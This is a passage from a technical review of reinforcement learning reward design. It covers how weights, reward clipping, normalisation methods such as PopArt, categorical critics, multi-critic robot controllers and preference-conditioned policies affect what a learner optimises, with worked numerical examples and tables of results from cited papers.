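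As α rose, the policies quickly began to respect the constraints, but task performance fell quickly when α rose too far. This is partly because the cart's task reward is at most 1 per step, while its constraint score can reach 3. Even with equal weights (α = 0.5), a cart that does nothing can outscore one that performs the task. A cart that earns 0.8 on the task and violates one constraint at every step scores 0.4 + 1 = 1.4, while a cart that stands still with its pole hanging down earns nothing on the task but satisfies all three constraints and scores 1.5.

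The combined score also hides this difference, because 1.4 and 1.5 look similar. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore recommend recording each objective's total separately, even when the learner maximises their sum. A designer can then see which compromise the policy has made, and whether a small change in α has switched it to another, as happened with the cart on a track at the start of this report. They also recommend reporting results separately for each group of users or type of situation, and measuring the worst episodes as well as the average. A car's average return could hide one fatal crash among thousands of good trips.

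### Choosing the weights directly

Separate curves show what each weight produces, but someone still has to choose between the results. Knox and colleagues suggest expressing every outcome in money, so that the terms can be added without weights. Governments put a value on small reductions in the risk of death, and the US Department of Transportation's figure for 2020 was $11.6 million per life. If a trip were worth $10 to everyone it affected and death were the only risk, driving would be worth the same as staying parked at one death per 1.16 million trips. Legal penalties and passengers' comfort are harder to value in money.

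In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) propose deriving the weights from people's choices. The designer first keeps asking why each aim matters until only basic aims remain, so that "avoid traffic" becomes "minimise time". The designer then finds measurable outcomes for these aims and removes redundant ones. Finally, a person chooses between pairs of imaginary results. If they would rather stay at home than accept one crash per 1,000 trips, a crash must weigh more than 1,000 completed trips. Each answer rules out roughly half of the remaining combinations of weights, so finding even a ratio of 75,000 to 1 need not take many questions.

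Shi and Knox give mathematical guarantees for the search but have not tested it on a driving system. The search relies on consistent answers, and people may find it hard to say whether they would accept one crash in 10,000 trips or only one in 100,000. The measurements can also fail. One of Shi and Knox's examples measures collisions by peak acceleration or jerk, but a heavy car may barely slow down when it hits a pedestrian. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) checks a finished reward by measuring how closely its ranking of outcomes matches a person's. This check also depends on people's answers, so it is unreliable if their stated preferences are not what they really believe.

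## Atari and simulated robots: reward range and stable learning

Halving a self-driving car's crash penalty to stabilise training also changes how much risk the car takes. The instability comes from the way a critic learns. Most critics learn by regression, in which the program squares the difference between each prediction and its target, then adjusts the network to reduce the average squared error.

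Suppose ordinary returns lie between 0 and 1, but one sample in a thousand carries a penalty of −100. A critic that predicts a value between 0 and 1 has a squared error of at least 10,000 on the rare sample, which adds about 10 to the average. All the other samples together add at most about 1. Each sample changes the prediction in proportion to its error, so the rare sample's effect is at least 100 times as large as any other's. With batches of 256 samples, about 23 per cent contain a penalty, and in those batches the penalty dominates the update.

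The large error is informative. Suppose a risky action normally returns 0.5 but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of returning −100, while a safe action always returns 0.45. The risky action averages about 0.40, so the safe one is better. A critic should learn this without the rare samples disrupting the rest of what it has learned.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested a similar case outside reinforcement learning. They trained a small network to read binary numbers between 0 and 1,023, but every thousandth number was 65,535. With ordinary training, the best learning rate was small enough to limit the damage from the large number, but the network then hardly improved on the other numbers before 65,535 appeared again.

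Reward size affects learning even without rare events. Doubling all the targets doubles the updates to a network's last layer and quadruples those to the layers below. *On Inductive Biases in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) points out that a learning rate that suits one task can therefore be far too high or too low for another. In *Automated vehicle's behavior decision making using deep reinforcement learning* (2018), a driving program learned almost nothing after its designers multiplied the reward by 100, although this does not change the best way to drive. They attributed the failure to oversized updates, which can make parts of a network output zero and stop learning.

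### Clipping in Atari games

DQN, published in 2015, combined Q-learning with a deep neural network and learned to play a varied set of Atari games using the same settings for each. Rewards in Pong stay between −1 and 1, while a single ghost in Ms. Pac-Man can be worth 1,600 points. DQN therefore clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1.

Reward clipping made no difference in Pong. In Ms. Pac-Man, it made a ghost worth the same as a pellet, although van Hasselt and colleagues put a pellet at only 25 points. The clipped learner would choose two pellets over a ghost worth 1,600 points, because the pellets count as 2 and the ghost as 1. It maximises the number of rewards instead of their sum. According to *Return-based Scaling* (2021), this happens to suit the design of many Atari games, so the results tend to be good.

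DQN also clipped the critic's errors to the same range. The critic's target can still be −100, but that sample changes its prediction no more than an error of 1 would. In the example of the risky action, the estimate then settles at about 0.499 instead of 0.40, so the learner chooses the risky action. Clipping the errors stops the rare penalty from disturbing the critic, but it also removes nearly all of the penalty's effect on the decision.

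### Normalising the targets with PopArt

Van Hasselt and colleagues proposed PopArt as a replacement for clipping. The name stands for "Preserving Outputs Precisely, while Adaptively Rescaling Targets". For each new target, the program does the following:

1. It updates a running mean and standard deviation of the targets.
2. It adjusts the weights of the network's last layer so that every prediction, converted back to the original units, stays the same.
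3. It subtracts the mean from the target and divides by the standard deviation.
4. It trains the network on this normalised target.

Suppose the mean is 10 and the standard deviation is 5. A network output of 2 represents a prediction of 2 × 5 + 10 = 20. If new data move the mean to 20 and the standard deviation to 10, the same output would represent 40. The second step changes the output to 0, so the prediction remains 20.

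In the test with binary numbers, normalising without this correction allowed a learning rate ten times higher, but each spike ruined the predictions for the small numbers. The full method performed much better, and could update its statistics quickly enough to adjust to a spike before training on it. If each new target has a weight of β in the running statistics, no normalised target can be larger than √((1 − β)/β), whatever its original size. This limit is about 100 at β = 0.0001, and about 1.5 at β ≈ 0.32, the value that worked best for PopArt in the test.

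Van Hasselt and colleagues measured the typical size of updates in each of 57 Atari games for several versions of Double DQN, an improved DQN. Without clipping, these sizes differed between games by a factor of more than a million, so no single learning rate could work. With clipping, they differed by a factor of almost 10,000. With PopArt and no clipping, they stayed between about 1 and 20 in 95 per cent of games.

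The scores changed less overall than the behaviour did. PopArt did at least as well as clipping in 32 of the 57 games, with a median improvement of 0.4 per cent and a mean improvement of 34 per cent. With the true rewards, the PopArt agent learned to hunt ghosts in Ms. Pac-Man and scored more. In Time Pilot, it learned to shoot the mothership quickly, which earns many points and leads to the next level. The clipped agent ignored the mothership and shot at anything that moved, but this safer strategy scored more in the long run. Van Hasselt and colleagues partly attribute this result to the discount factor of 0.99, which limited both agents to planning about a dozen seconds ahead.

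The benefit was larger when one agent learned all 57 games. *Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) added PopArt to IMPALA, a system for training on many games at once. The scores are medians across the games, with human performance set at 100 per cent.

| Agent | Clipped rewards | Unclipped rewards |
|---|---|---|
| IMPALA | barely 60% | close to 0% |
| IMPALA with PopArt | 110% | 101% |

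Without normalisation, the games with the largest scores produce the largest updates to the shared network. Clipping reduces this imbalance but does not remove it, because some games give rewards far more often than others.

PopArt may not help when rewards are very small. *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* (2026) multiplied the rewards in Catch, a simple game, by each of three factors. It trained A2C, a standard actor-critic algorithm, 12 times per factor. Random play scores close to 0.

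| Reward multiplied by | A2C | A2C with PopArt |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.005 |
| 1 | 0.993 | 0.975 |
| 1,000 | 0.002 | 0.996 |

A lower limit on the standard deviation may have caused the failure at 0.001. Programs often include such a limit to avoid dividing by a number close to zero, but very small targets would then remain very small after the division.

Normalisation also does not change the proportions between returns. In the first example, the standard deviation over many samples is about 3.2. Dividing by it changes the penalty to about −31 and reduces the range of the ordinary returns to 0.3, so the penalty is still 100 times as large as the largest ordinary return.

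### A common range in the Control Suite

Designers of new tasks can choose a convenient reward range from the start. *DeepMind Control Suite* (Tassa, Doron and colleagues, 2018) uses rewards between 0 and 1 and builds many of them with a function called tolerance, which takes a measurement, a target interval and a margin. The function returns 1 inside the interval and falls smoothly outside it, reaching a chosen value when the measurement is one margin away from the interval.

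For example, a designer might want a robot's torso at least 1.2 metres above the ground and have the reward fall in a straight line from 1 to 0 over a margin of 0.6 metres below that height. A height of 1.3 metres then scores 1, 0.9 metres scores 0.5 and 0.6 metres scores 0. Other curves approach 0 without reaching it, so even a robot far from the target can earn slightly more by moving closer. Averaging or multiplying several such terms gives a number between 0 and 1, as *dm_control* notes, so the designer can combine them without recalculating the range.

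Researchers still build rewards this way. In *MIMIC-MJX*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained a virtual rat to run at a set speed. The reward is 1 at 0.5 metres per second and falls linearly to 0 at a standstill and at 1 metre per second. In another task, the rat has to climb out of a bowl, and its reward is a score for distance from the centre multiplied by a score for staying upright, so rolling out earns little.

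Because the suite's tasks share a maximum score of 1,000, no task can dominate an average. Atari scores have no such limit. Researchers usually subtract the score of random play and divide by the difference between human and random scores, which puts a human at 100 per cent but sets no maximum. A score of 50 times the human level on one game can raise the average over 57 games by nearly 90 percentage points. This is why the median and mean improvements from PopArt could differ so much.

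Even when tasks share a reward range, equal scores can represent different levels of performance. The suite's running robot receives a reward equal to a tenth of its speed in metres per second, capped at 1, so a return of 500 can mean a steady 5 metres per second. In the pendulum task, the reward is 1 when the pole is within 30 degrees of vertical and 0 otherwise, so a return of 500 means that the pole was upright half the time. The cap also means that running at 12 metres per second gets the same reward as running at 10, so the return does not reflect that improvement.

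### Compressing large returns

Between clipping and leaving returns alone, a program can compress them. DreamerV3, a 2023 algorithm that learns a model of its environment, uses a function called symlog:

symlog(x) = sign(x) × ln(1 + |x|).

The logarithmic transform leaves small numbers almost unchanged and shrinks large ones. A return of 0.1 becomes 0.095, 1 becomes 0.69, 100 becomes 4.6 and 10,000 becomes 9.2. Unlike clipping, it keeps the reward for eating a ghost larger than the reward for eating a pellet. In the regression example, the compressed penalty of −4.6 adds about 0.02 to the average squared error, while the ordinary returns can add as much as 0.48.

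The drawback appears when outcomes are random. A critic trained on compressed returns learns the average of the compressed returns, which usually differs from the average return after compression. For the risky action, converting the result back gives an estimate of 0.49 instead of 0.40, and the learner again prefers it to the safe action. *Return-based Scaling* describes such transformations as shifting the emphasis of learning, because they shrink large errors but not small ones.

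*Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks* (2023) applied DreamerV3's stabilising methods to PPO. With clipped Atari rewards, PPO performed about equally well with and without these methods. With unclipped rewards, the methods recovered most of the performance that PPO had lost, but did slightly worse than clipping. The comparison used all the methods together, so it does not measure the effect of compression alone.

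### Critics with a fixed range

A critic can assign probabilities to a fixed set of possible returns instead of predicting one number. Such critics are now common, according to *Low-Rank Adaptation for Critic Learning in Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026). If the allowed returns are 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100, the program can represent a target of 60 as a 60 per cent probability of 50 and a 40 per cent probability of 75, which average to 60. It trains the critic to match these probabilities using cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification. To get a single prediction, it takes the average of the possible returns, weighted by the critic's probabilities.

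This helps because a probability can be wrong by at most 1. The gradient on each of the network's outputs equals that error, so it has the same limit whether the target is −100 or 0.5. The critic can still learn that −100 has a probability of 0.001, and its average then includes the full penalty. The table compares the methods on the risky action, assuming unlimited training data.

| Method | Estimate for the risky action | Choice against a certain 0.45 |
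|---|---|---|
| Squared error, with or without PopArt | 0.40 | Safe |
| Rewards clipped at −1 | 0.50 | Risky |
| Errors clipped at 1 | 0.50 | Risky |
| Average of compressed returns | 0.49 | Risky |
| Probabilities over −100 to 100 | 0.40 | Safe |
| Probabilities over −10 to 10 | 0.49 | Risky |

In the last row, the range is too narrow, so the program has to record the penalty as −10. But a wide range has a drawback too. *Learning the Supports for Categorical Critic in Reinforcement Learning* (Chang, Osa and Harada, 2026) used a baseline with 128 bins between −100 and 100, each about 1.6 wide. All the ordinary returns in the example would fall into one or two of these bins, and small differences between them would give the critic a weak signal.

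Chang and colleagues therefore let the critic learn its own range. One term in their training objective penalises a wide range. The program spreads each target over neighbouring bins, and a second term requires the range to cover nearly all of that spread. Without the first term, the range grew indefinitely, because a critic can make its classification task trivial by widening the bins until every target falls into the same one. Without the second, the range became too narrow on tasks where returns grew during training.

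The experiments covered 11 Control Suite tasks, with 10 training runs each. The new method matched the fixed range on most tasks and clearly beat it on some, especially those with humanoid robots. Giving the ordinary critic the final range that the new method had learned helped on two tasks, but was not enough on two others where the best range kept widening as the robot improved. On two tasks, neither version improved on plain regression. The learned ranges were almost symmetric around zero. Control Suite returns can't be negative, so roughly half the bins covered impossible values.

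Cross-entropy may have other advantages. *Rectifying Regression in Reinforcement Learning* (Ayoub, Szepesvári and colleagues, 2025) argues that a critic's average absolute error is a better indicator of the resulting policy's quality than average squared error, and that cross-entropy is better matched to absolute error. In the paper's experiments with linear critics, cross-entropy could outperform squared error.

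Any fixed limit inside the critic assumes a certain reward scale. *Distributional Soft Actor-Critic with Three Refinements* (2023) tested a critic that clipped its targets with a fixed boundary of 20. On a simulated running robot, this version struggled to learn when the rewards were multiplied by 0.1 or 0.01. The paper's own method adjusts the critic's updates to the spread of the returns.

### Scaling the rewards to fit the range

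If the critic's range is fixed, the program can rescale the rewards until the returns fit. SimbaV2, which Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) describe in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*, keeps a running discounted total of the rewards in each episode. (The paper's formula multiplies the old total by 1 − γ, presumably a misprint for γ.) It then divides each reward by the larger of two numbers:

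- the standard deviation of the running totals
- the largest total so far, divided by the upper limit of the critic's range.

Suppose the critic's range is −5 to 5, and the program divides each total by the standard deviation of the totals or by one-fifth of their maximum, whichever is larger. Early in training, the totals have a standard deviation of 20 and a maximum of 60. The program divides by 20, because 60/5 is only 12, and the largest scaled total is 3. Later, the policy becomes consistent and nearly always reaches about 95, with a standard deviation of 2. Dividing by 2 would give about 47.5, far outside the range, so the program divides by 95/5 = 19, which gives about 5.

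Lee and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time and trained each version on 57 simulated control tasks with three random seeds. MuJoCo scores are relative to an earlier algorithm's and can exceed 1, while scores on the 21 easier Control Suite tasks have a maximum of 1.

| Version | MuJoCo (5 tasks) | Easier Control Suite (21 tasks) | All 57 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full SimbaV2 | 1.617 | 0.874 | 0.892 |
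| Squared error instead of probabilities | 1.343 | 0.868 | 0.846 |
| No reward scaling | 1.395 | 0.852 | 0.852 |
| No bound on the returns | 1.620 | 0.824 | 0.868 |

Scaling and the probability-based critic mattered most in MuJoCo, where rewards vary more. The bound mattered most on easy tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart, where a good policy gets nearly the same high return every time, so the standard deviation shrinks. The overall differences are small compared with their confidence intervals of about ±0.05. The five MuJoCo tasks account for about half of the overall loss in the second and third rows, because their scores have no upper limit.

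FlashSAC, a successor to SimbaV2, uses nearly the same reward scaling. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) started from a plain network and added FlashSAC's stabilising parts one by one. The size of the network's weights and updates stayed under control, and the critic's training problem became better conditioned with each addition, meaning that one learning rate suited all directions of change more evenly. Reward scaling and the probability-based critic were added together, so the experiment can't separate their effects. A humanoid robot trained with FlashSAC walked on real flat ground after about 20 minutes of training, while PPO took 3 hours with the same reward. Much of that gain probably comes from larger networks and reuse of old data.

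The two formulas handle a rare failure penalty differently. SimbaV2's printed formula tracks the largest total, while FlashSAC's tracks the largest magnitude, positive or negative. If the totals follow the earlier example, SimbaV2 divides by the standard deviation of 3.2, so the penalty becomes −31 and the critic records it as −5. This is equivalent to an unscaled penalty of about −16, which is too small to make the learner choose the safe action. FlashSAC divides by 100/5 = 20, which fits the whole penalty into the range but compresses the ordinary returns to between 0 and 0.05.

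*Momba* (2026) applies the same idea to several objectives and scales each reward term by the largest return observed for it. This keeps the terms at similar sizes but changes their relative weights in the sum. If the speed term has returned up to 100 and the energy term up to 20, scaling both to a maximum of 5 divides speed by 20 and energy by 4. Energy then counts five times as much relative to speed as it did under the original weights. The observed maximum can also rise during training, which shifts the balance again. A similar choice arises when language models are trained on several reward scores.

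### Which changes alter the task

Some of these methods only make learning easier, while others can change which policy is best.

| Change | Does the best policy stay the same? |
|---|---|
| Multiply every reward by the same positive number | Yes |
| Normalise the critic's targets and convert its predictions back (PopArt) | Yes |
| Add a constant to every reward | Only if the policy can't affect how long episodes last |
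| Clip or compress each reward | Not in general |
| Limit the critic's range | Only if all the returns fit |
| Scale each reward term separately | Not in general, because it changes the weights |

Multiplying rewards by a constant can still change which policy is best in SAC, the algorithm SimbaV2 and FlashSAC build on, because SAC adds a bonus for acting unpredictably. If the weight of that bonus stays fixed, halving the rewards makes the bonus count for more relative to them, which favours more random behaviour. FlashSAC avoids this by automatically adjusting the weight to keep randomness at a set level.

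Subtracting a constant can make values much easier for a critic to learn. *Return-based Scaling* describes an Atari game with a large negative reward at every step. A new critic predicts values near zero, and its average prediction can take 500 million frames to become accurate. PopArt can subtract the mean safely because it does so only inside the critic and adds the mean back to every prediction. Subtracting the mean from the rewards would change the relative value of short and long episodes, so Lee and colleagues scale the rewards but never shift them.

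*Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) tested reward shifts on four simulated tasks by adding constants that made the rewards all positive or all negative. When they were all negative, a standard learner repeated the same failure, for the same reason that some walking robots learn to fall. The proposed remedy is to give failure states a deliberately low value, which has the same effect as a failure penalty.

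### What a failure penalty does to the critic

None of the ablations above isolates the effect of a failure penalty. Chang and colleagues used only the Control Suite, and about half of the SimbaV2 experiments were also run on it. Its tasks never end in failure and have no penalties, so good results there are little evidence of how these critics handle a rare penalty of −100.

A failure can disturb the critic even without a penalty, because ending the episode removes all future reward. If a racing car earns 1 per step at γ = 0.99, its discounted future reward is 100 just before a collision and 0 just after, so two nearly identical positions on the track can have very different targets. *ReBound* (2026) reduces this gap for a car that can recover from a crash and drive on. If recovery takes 50 steps without reward, the discounted future reward after the collision is about 61, and the critic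 has to learn a drop of about 39 instead of 100. The smaller drop also deters crashes less, which is reasonable only if the collision does little damage.

The task then never ends, so *ReBound* can also subtract the average reward without changing which policy is best. With an average of 0.9 per step, about 90 points of every prediction are the same in all states. With those points removed, the critic mainly has to learn how the states differ.

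*Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (2022) comes closest to testing the penalty itself, though it measured game scores rather than the critic's errors. It trained agents whose episodes an outside observer can cut short, with and without a penalty for being stopped. These are the results on four simplified Atari games.

| Game | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Space Invaders | 9.7 ± 1.1 | 7.7 ± 1.4 |
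| Seaquest | 1.4 ± 0.8 | 2.4 ± 1 |
| Breakout | 8.2 ± 0.3 | 2.3 ± 2.3 |
| Asterix | 1 ± 0.2 | 1.7 ± 0.1 |

The paper's text lists Space Invaders among the games where penalties helped, but its table shows a lower score with penalties. In Breakout, the score fell by almost three quarters with the penalty. The agent may have become too cautious, or its value estimates may have become less accurate, and the scores alone can't show which. An experimenter could test this by varying only the size of the penalty and recording the critic's error on states from which the agent never fails.

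## Robots that learn a separate value for each objective

Most of the critics described so far predict the sum of all reward terms, so a rare penalty of −100 can disturb their predictions of everything else. A designer can instead give each term its own critic and combine the predictions afterwards, so that the critic for speed isn't trained on the penalty for a fall.

MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, prove that when a reward is a fixed weighted sum of terms, its true value is the same weighted sum of the terms' true values. If a policy will earn 60 for speed and −20 for energy, and both weights are 1, its true value is 40 whether one critic learns the total or two critics learn the terms separately. Any gain from learning separate values must therefore come from better estimates or from rescaling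 the terms before adding them.

Rescaling each term's advantages before adding them can greatly reduce the number of tries a robot needs. Many robots learn with PPO, which makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic predicted and less likely if it turned out worse. The difference between the outcome and the prediction is called the action's advantage. Suppose a robot can step onto a ledge or beside it, and the foothold term has an advantage of +1 for the ledge and −1 for the ground. The choice doesn't affect speed, but the speed term varies for other reasons, and its advantage has a standard deviation of 10. If the program adds the two advantages as they are, the robot needs about 200 tries of each foothold before the difference between their averages is twice its standard error. If the program first divides each term's advantages by their own standard deviation, the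 speed term's standard deviation falls to 1 and the robot needs only about two tries of each.

The division also changes the relative weights, as scaling each reward term did in *Momba*. Here the foothold counts ten times as much relative to speed. A designer could have done the same by multiplying the foothold's weight by ten, but would have needed to know the size of the noise. The relative weights also shift during training. Once a robot rarely collides with anything, the advantages of its collision term become small, and dividing by their standard deviation enlarges them again. The robot then no longer maximises any fixed weighted sum.

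### One critic for each group of terms

The reward for walking can have a dozen terms, so designers usually sort them into groups and train one critic per group. In *RobotKeyframing*, Zargarbashi, Cheng and colleagues (2024) trained a four-legged robot to reach given positions or poses at given times while moving like a dog. The robot receives the reward for a pose once, at the set time, but receives the reward for natural movement at every step. Suppose it gets 0.1 per step for natural movement and 5 for the pose. Without discounting, the total reward for natural movement is half the pose reward over 25 steps and twice the pose reward over 100, so a weight that suits one interval is wrong for the other.

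Their program rescales each group's advantages separately, then weights and adds them. They tuned this multi-critic version and an ordinary single-critic version for intervals of 25 to 50 steps, then retrained both with the same weights for intervals of up to 100 steps. The multi-critic version learned about as fast as before, while the single-critic version took much longer to improve.

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Humanoid Standing-up Control across Diverse Postures*, found a much larger effect. They trained a humanoid robot to stand up from the ground, a platform, a wall and a slope, with separate critics for the task, the style of movement, smoothness and staying upright afterwards. In simulation, it succeeded in 94 to nearly 100 per cent of attempts, depending on the surface, but with a single critic it never succeeded. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of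 the extra critics from the effect of the rescaling.

Separate critics also suit tasks with conflicting objectives. A walking robot saves energy by keeping its body level, but tilting the body helps an arm to reach further. *Multi-critic Learning for Whole-body End-effector Twist Tracking* (Elanjimattathil Vijayan, Cramariuc and colleagues, 2025) used separate critics for walking, arm movement and footstep timing to train an ANYmal robot with an arm. In simulation, the hand's average position error was 1.8 cm while the robot stood and 3.6 cm while it walked, compared with 3.9 cm and 4.4 cm for the best of the other controllers. Those controllers had different designs, so the gap doesn't measure how much the extra critics helped. The robot had trained only with a slow walk, but it could also trot in simulation when given a trotting pattern, which the researchers attribute to the separate critic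 for footsteps.

The groups still need weights. *PUMA* (2026), a system for four-legged parkour, gives tracking a weight of 3, footholds 1.5 and regularisation 1. *APEX* (2025), which trains robots to imitate recorded movements, weights its task and style groups equally. *APEX* rescales each group separately, but *PUMA* and the navigation system *GUIDE* (2026) rescale only the weighted sum, which leaves the balance between groups unchanged. In the foothold example, noise from speed would still hide the foothold signal, so any benefit in these two systems has to come from better value estimates.

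### Why more critics can do worse

Learning a separate value for each objective does not guarantee better estimates, because several predictions are harder to learn than one. MacGlashan and colleagues modified SAC, which trains two critics and uses the lower prediction to counter overestimates. They gave each critic network one output per reward term, which adds less computation than a whole network per term. In eight simulated tasks, a straightforward version did much worse than ordinary SAC.

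One cause was that the method took the lower of two critics' predictions separately for each term. Suppose one critic predicts 5 for speed and 3 for balance, and the other predicts 3 and 5. Both totals are 8, but the lower predictions add up to 6. The researchers fixed this by taking all the predictions from whichever critic had the lower total. They also adjusted the updates so that learning one term interfered less with learning another. With both changes, the method did slightly better than SAC on average, although its results varied more.

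Separate predictions also help a designer find faults. MacGlashan and colleagues measure a term's influence by removing it from the sum and checking how much the policy's preferred action changes. A term can have a large value but almost no influence if the robot receives it whatever it does. A survival bonus would often be such a term for a robot in no danger of falling.

### Objectives as a logical formula

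With separate critics, the designer can also replace the weighted sum with another rule. *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic* (El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso, presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2025) scores each objective between 0 and 1 at every step, where 1 means complete fulfilment. The discounted return can't exceed 1/(1−γ), so multiplying a critic's prediction by 1−γ puts it on the same scale. At γ = 0.99, a predicted return of 60 becomes an expected fulfilment of 0.6.

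The program combines the fulfilments x₁ to xₙ with a power mean:

((x₁ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ)/n)^(1/p).

The power mean is the ordinary mean when p = 1, becomes the geometric mean as p approaches 0, and approaches the lowest fulfilment as p falls towards minus infinity. With p = −1, fulfilments of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2 combine to 0.415. Raising the 0.2 to 0.3 increases the result to 0.540, while raising a 0.9 to 1.0 increases it only to 0.422. Unlike the smooth max in the plasma controllers, the power mean never falls when an objective improves.

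Designers write their priorities as formulas with these operations:

- **AND** is a power mean with p at or below 0.
- **NOT** turns x into 1 − x.
- **OR** combines the two: "a or b" means "not (not a and not b)". With p = 0, fulfilments of 0.9 and 0.2 give 0.42 under AND and 0.72 under OR.
- **An offset** δ makes an objective less urgent by turning x into (x + δ)/(1 + δ). With δ = 0.5, an objective with no fulfilment counts as 0.33.

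For a simulated moon lander, the formula joins five objectives with AND. The offset is zero for being near the landing pad, 0.1 each for being very near it, touching down with the legs and having landed, and 0.5 for saving fuel. Since AND gives the most importance to the lowest values, the lander first learns to approach the pad and only later to save fuel. The formula stays the same throughout training, so the critics don't have the changing targets that may have disrupted the plasma controller's reward schedule.

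The formula applies to the critics' predictions, not to each step's rewards. An action can therefore reduce one fulfilment for a while if this improves the overall result later. However, a policy can also get credit for meeting objectives at different times when they need to be met together. A plasma needs the right shape and the right current at once, but a controller that alternated between them would score about 0.5, compared with about 0 if the formula were applied to each step's rewards.

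A high combined score guarantees a minimum for every objective. With two objectives and p = −2, a combined score of 0.9 means that both objectives score at least about 0.82. (The paper gives 0.38, but by its own formula that is the minimum for a combined score of 0.5.) An ordinary mean of 0.5 doesn't guarantee a minimum above 0, because one objective could be at 1 and the other at 0. These guarantees apply to the critics' predictions, so their reliability depends on how accurate the critics are.

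The designer sets priorities by choosing what counts as completely fulfilling an objective, as with the plasma controllers' good and bad values. A speed of 1 metre per second scores 0.5 if the top of the scale is 2 metres per second, but 0.2 if the top is 5, and this choice can determine which objective the robot works on.

### Testing the formulas

El Mabsout and colleagues train policies with Balanced Policy Gradient, an extension of DDPG, which adjusts a policy towards the actions that its critic rates most highly. In Balanced Policy Gradient, the critic predicts a fulfilment for each objective, the formula combines these predictions, and the policy moves towards actions that raise the result. An overestimate could make a neglected objective look fulfilled, so the algorithm also pulls the predictions towards the fulfilment achieved in recorded episodes. In a test on the one-legged hopper,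 under settings chosen to provoke overestimates, this reduced the average error from 0.627 to 0.146.

The researchers compared their algorithm with four others on four simulated tasks, with 10 training runs each. Their algorithm trained on formulas, but they scored every policy by the task's original reward. The table shows the steps needed to reach a set score on two of the tasks. CrossQ is a recent algorithm designed to learn from little data.

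| Task | Balanced Policy Gradient | CrossQ | DDPG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moon lander | 20,000 | 36,000 | 128,000 |
| Hopper | 27,400 | 66,600 | 154,400 |

The paper's main claim is up to 500 per cent better sample efficiency than SAC. Read literally, this means SAC needed six times as many steps on its worst task. The advantage over CrossQ, a more demanding comparison, was about twofold.

The power mean doesn't account for all of this advantage, because the formulas also contain different information from the original rewards. The hopper's original reward is a survival bonus of 1 per step, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. The formula has no survival bonus and requires every limb to move forward. When the researchers trained their algorithm without the formula, the hopper often stood still and collected about 1,000 points from the bonus. After 48,000 steps it averaged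 750 points, compared with 2,289 with the formula. A weighted sum of the new terms might also have stopped the hopper from standing still. El Mabsout and colleagues acknowledge that their algorithm's final performance is lower when training continues for longer.

### One policy for many weights

A designer who doesn't know the right weights can train one policy that takes them as an input, like the network that learned a humanoid's trade-offs across six objectives. The program draws new weights for each training episode, gives them to the policy and the critic, and uses them to update the policy. After training, the user can change the weights, even during an episode.

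Shi, Lynch and Agapitos, in *UCB-driven Utility Function Search for Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, point out that such a policy needs a large network and long training, and may respond badly to weights it was not trained on. They instead train several smaller policies, each for part of the range of weights. Their program chooses the next weights to train on by predicting which would extend the known trade-offs most, with extra credit for uncertain predictions.

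Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, keep a single policy and apply the weights at a different point in the calculation. Their method, D³PO, modifies PPO, which limits how far each round of updates can change the policy. PPO does this by clipping policy updates, rather than rewards, based on the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one. Typically, once this ratio exceeds 1.2, a positive advantage no longer raises it, and once it falls below 0.8, a negative advantage no longer lowers it. Updates that move the probability back towards its old value still apply.

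Suppose an action has advantages of +1 and −0.9 on two equally weighted objectives, and its ratio has reached 1.3. Applying the weights first gives a combined advantage of +0.05, so clipping removes the update. D³PO clips each objective's update before applying the weights. The +1 contributes nothing and the −0.9 contributes −0.45, which makes the action less likely.

Ambadkar and colleagues describe this as saving a valid learning signal. But the update makes the action less likely, even though it is slightly better than average at these weights. Their equations suggest that D³PO instead limits changes that conflict with any objective. While the ratio is between 0.8 and 1.2, both methods produce the same update. Outside that range, if the objectives conflict, D³PO always pulls the ratio back.

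The researchers also measured how much the objectives conflict. Applying the weights first cancelled up to 65 per cent of the total size of the advantages, and pairs of objectives often pushed the policy in opposing directions in 30 to 55 per cent of training steps. A weighted sum is supposed to let gains and losses offset each other, and D³PO's updates cancel in the same way within the clipping range, so these figures don't show that cancellation is harmful.

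The results are better evidence. The researchers compared three versions on simulated robots, with five runs of 1.5 million steps each. The numbers are hypervolumes in units of 100,000.

| Robot | Weight, then clip | Rescale, weight, then clip | Clip, then weight (D³PO) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 1.50 ± 0.17 | 2.67 ± 0.11 | 3.76 ± 0.11 |
| Hopper | 1.23 ± 0.03 | 1.25 ± 0.16 | 1.30 ± 0.03 |
| Ant (four-legged) | 1.53 ± 0.11 | 1.60 ± 0.19 | 1.91 ± 0.18 |

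The paper states that clipping each objective separately helped more than rescaling, particularly for the humanoid. But in its table, rescaling helped the humanoid slightly more, with a gain of 1.17 against 1.09 for clipping. Clipping mattered more for the ant, and the differences for the hopper are small.

D³PO also has a training term that makes the policy's actions differ in proportion to the difference in weights. Without this term, the humanoid behaved in almost the same way whatever the weights, and hypervolume fell to 2.32. With longer training, the full method reached 4.03, against 2.08 for the best of five other methods. It also had the largest hypervolume on a building-heating task with nine objectives. D³PO still maximises a weighted sum, so it can't reach concave parts of the Pareto front.

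### Do the weights control the behaviour?

A large hypervolume doesn't show that a policy follows its weights. If a robot ran fast when asked to save energy and slowly when asked to hurry, it would produce the same set of outcomes, and so the same hypervolume, as one that did what it was asked. Expected utility, another common score, has a similar weakness because it is calculated from the best available outcome for each set of weights, even if the policy would produce a different one when given those weights.

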